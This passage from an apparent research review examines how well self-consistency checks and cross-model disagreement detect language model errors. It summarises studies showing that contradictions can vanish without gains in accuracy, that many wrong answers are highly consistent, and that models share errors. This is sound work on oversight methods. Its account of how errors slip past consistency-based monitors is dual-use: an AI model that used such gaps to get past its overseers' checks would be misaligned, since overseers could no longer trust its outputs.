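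Within every model, larger gaps between the two answers went with larger errors, with correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. These correlations use one wording of each question, so they do not show whether persistent gaps predict errors better than random ones. Part of the correlation is arithmetic, because if two answers are 0.5 apart, at least one must be 0.25 or more from the truth. A small gap does not guarantee accuracy, as the average error was still 0.21 to 0.41 when the gap was small.

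Which answer to trust depends on the model. When Gemini's two answers were far apart, the one computed from the sub-claims was closer to the truth 64% of the time. For Haiku, it was closer only 28% of the time. An overseer who knows only that the answers conflict cannot tell which to trust, and would need to test the model on some problems with known answers to find out.

### Asking separately or all at once

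In the tests on SNLI and in Potash's study, the model never sees its other answers. In *Time as Structure*, Zhyrko, Verberne and Han (2026) compared this approach with asking everything in one request. They used six British employment appeal judgments about whether someone had filed a claim in time. One judgment falls under two statutes, so there are seven cases.

For each case, a model had to give the filing date, the deadline, the last day the claim would have been in time, the number of days late, a verdict of "in time" or "late," and whether the filing complied with the limit. These answers have to be consistent with one another. For example, the number of days late must equal the filing date minus the deadline. The table leaves out answers that a program could not read, so some totals are below seven.

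| Model | Contradictory cases, asked separately | Contradictory cases, one request | Correct verdicts, asked separately | Correct verdicts, one request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Gemma 4 (small version) | 4 of 5 | 0 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 7 | 4 of 6 |

GPT-5.4 contradicted itself in four of the seven cases when it answered the questions separately and in none when it answered them together, but it got one fewer verdict right when it answered them together. Contradictions can therefore disappear without any gain in accuracy. A difference of one verdict in so few cases could easily be chance, so the study does not show that asking everything together makes a model less accurate.

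This can happen because a model that sees its earlier answers can fit the later ones to them. If it gets the deadline wrong, it can subtract correctly from the wrong date and reach a matching verdict. It can't do this when each question is asked separately, so an overseer looking for errors should ask that way. A single request is better suited to producing an answer that reads coherently, but it doesn't guarantee one. In another experiment by Zhyrko and colleagues, GPT-5.4 gave its working and its verdict in one response, and in two of seven cases the verdict contradicted the working.

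### Errors that leave no contradiction

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) explain in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* why checking for disagreement cannot reveal some errors. A model that accepts both the claim that 61 is smaller than 72 and the claim that 61 is larger than 72 has contradicted itself. A model that accepts only the second claim is wrong, but it has accepted one claim and rejected the other, as a correct model would, so someone who could not compare the numbers would not notice the error. The same is true when a model wrongly accepts a hypothesis and all its atoms.

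If two models both accept two claims that contradict each other, they must share an error, because at least one of the claims is false. Researchers measured shared errors on three datasets, including one of entailment judgments, and found that 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. They could prove from contradictions alone that at least 2% to 11% were false.

Consistent errors are also common in newer models. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from finance exams and company reports, then repeated each question with changes such as paraphrasing, translation or reordered options. The same calculation as for SNLI, applied to their counts, shows that an answer was right 94% of the time when the model was highly consistent across versions and 66% of the time when it was not. Consistency is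 therefore informative, but 60% of the wrong answers were highly consistent. In more than three-quarters of those, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

As models improve, errors that they repeat every time may make up a growing share of their remaining errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models of different sizes each trivia or science question repeatedly. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but they repeated the same error every time about as often as smaller models did, or slightly more often. A detector based on variation between answers did no better than chance on the repeated errors.

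More consistent models can even make more mistakes. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models write something with a given property, such as an example of a medical concept, and later judge whether what they had written had that property. The models that agreed with themselves more often also reproduced more physician-confirmed clinical errors. Ten models are too few to establish a general rule, but the result is a reason not to choose a model for its consistency alone.

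Disagreement with a second model can reveal some errors that a model makes consistently. Gorbett and Jana (2026) found in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* that disagreement between models predicted errors better than a single model's own uncertainty. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong.

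But models do share errors. Zhang and colleagues found 159 items on which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong. If their errors were independent, there would have been about 45. Choosing models from different families may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read truth judgments from models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With another type, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%.
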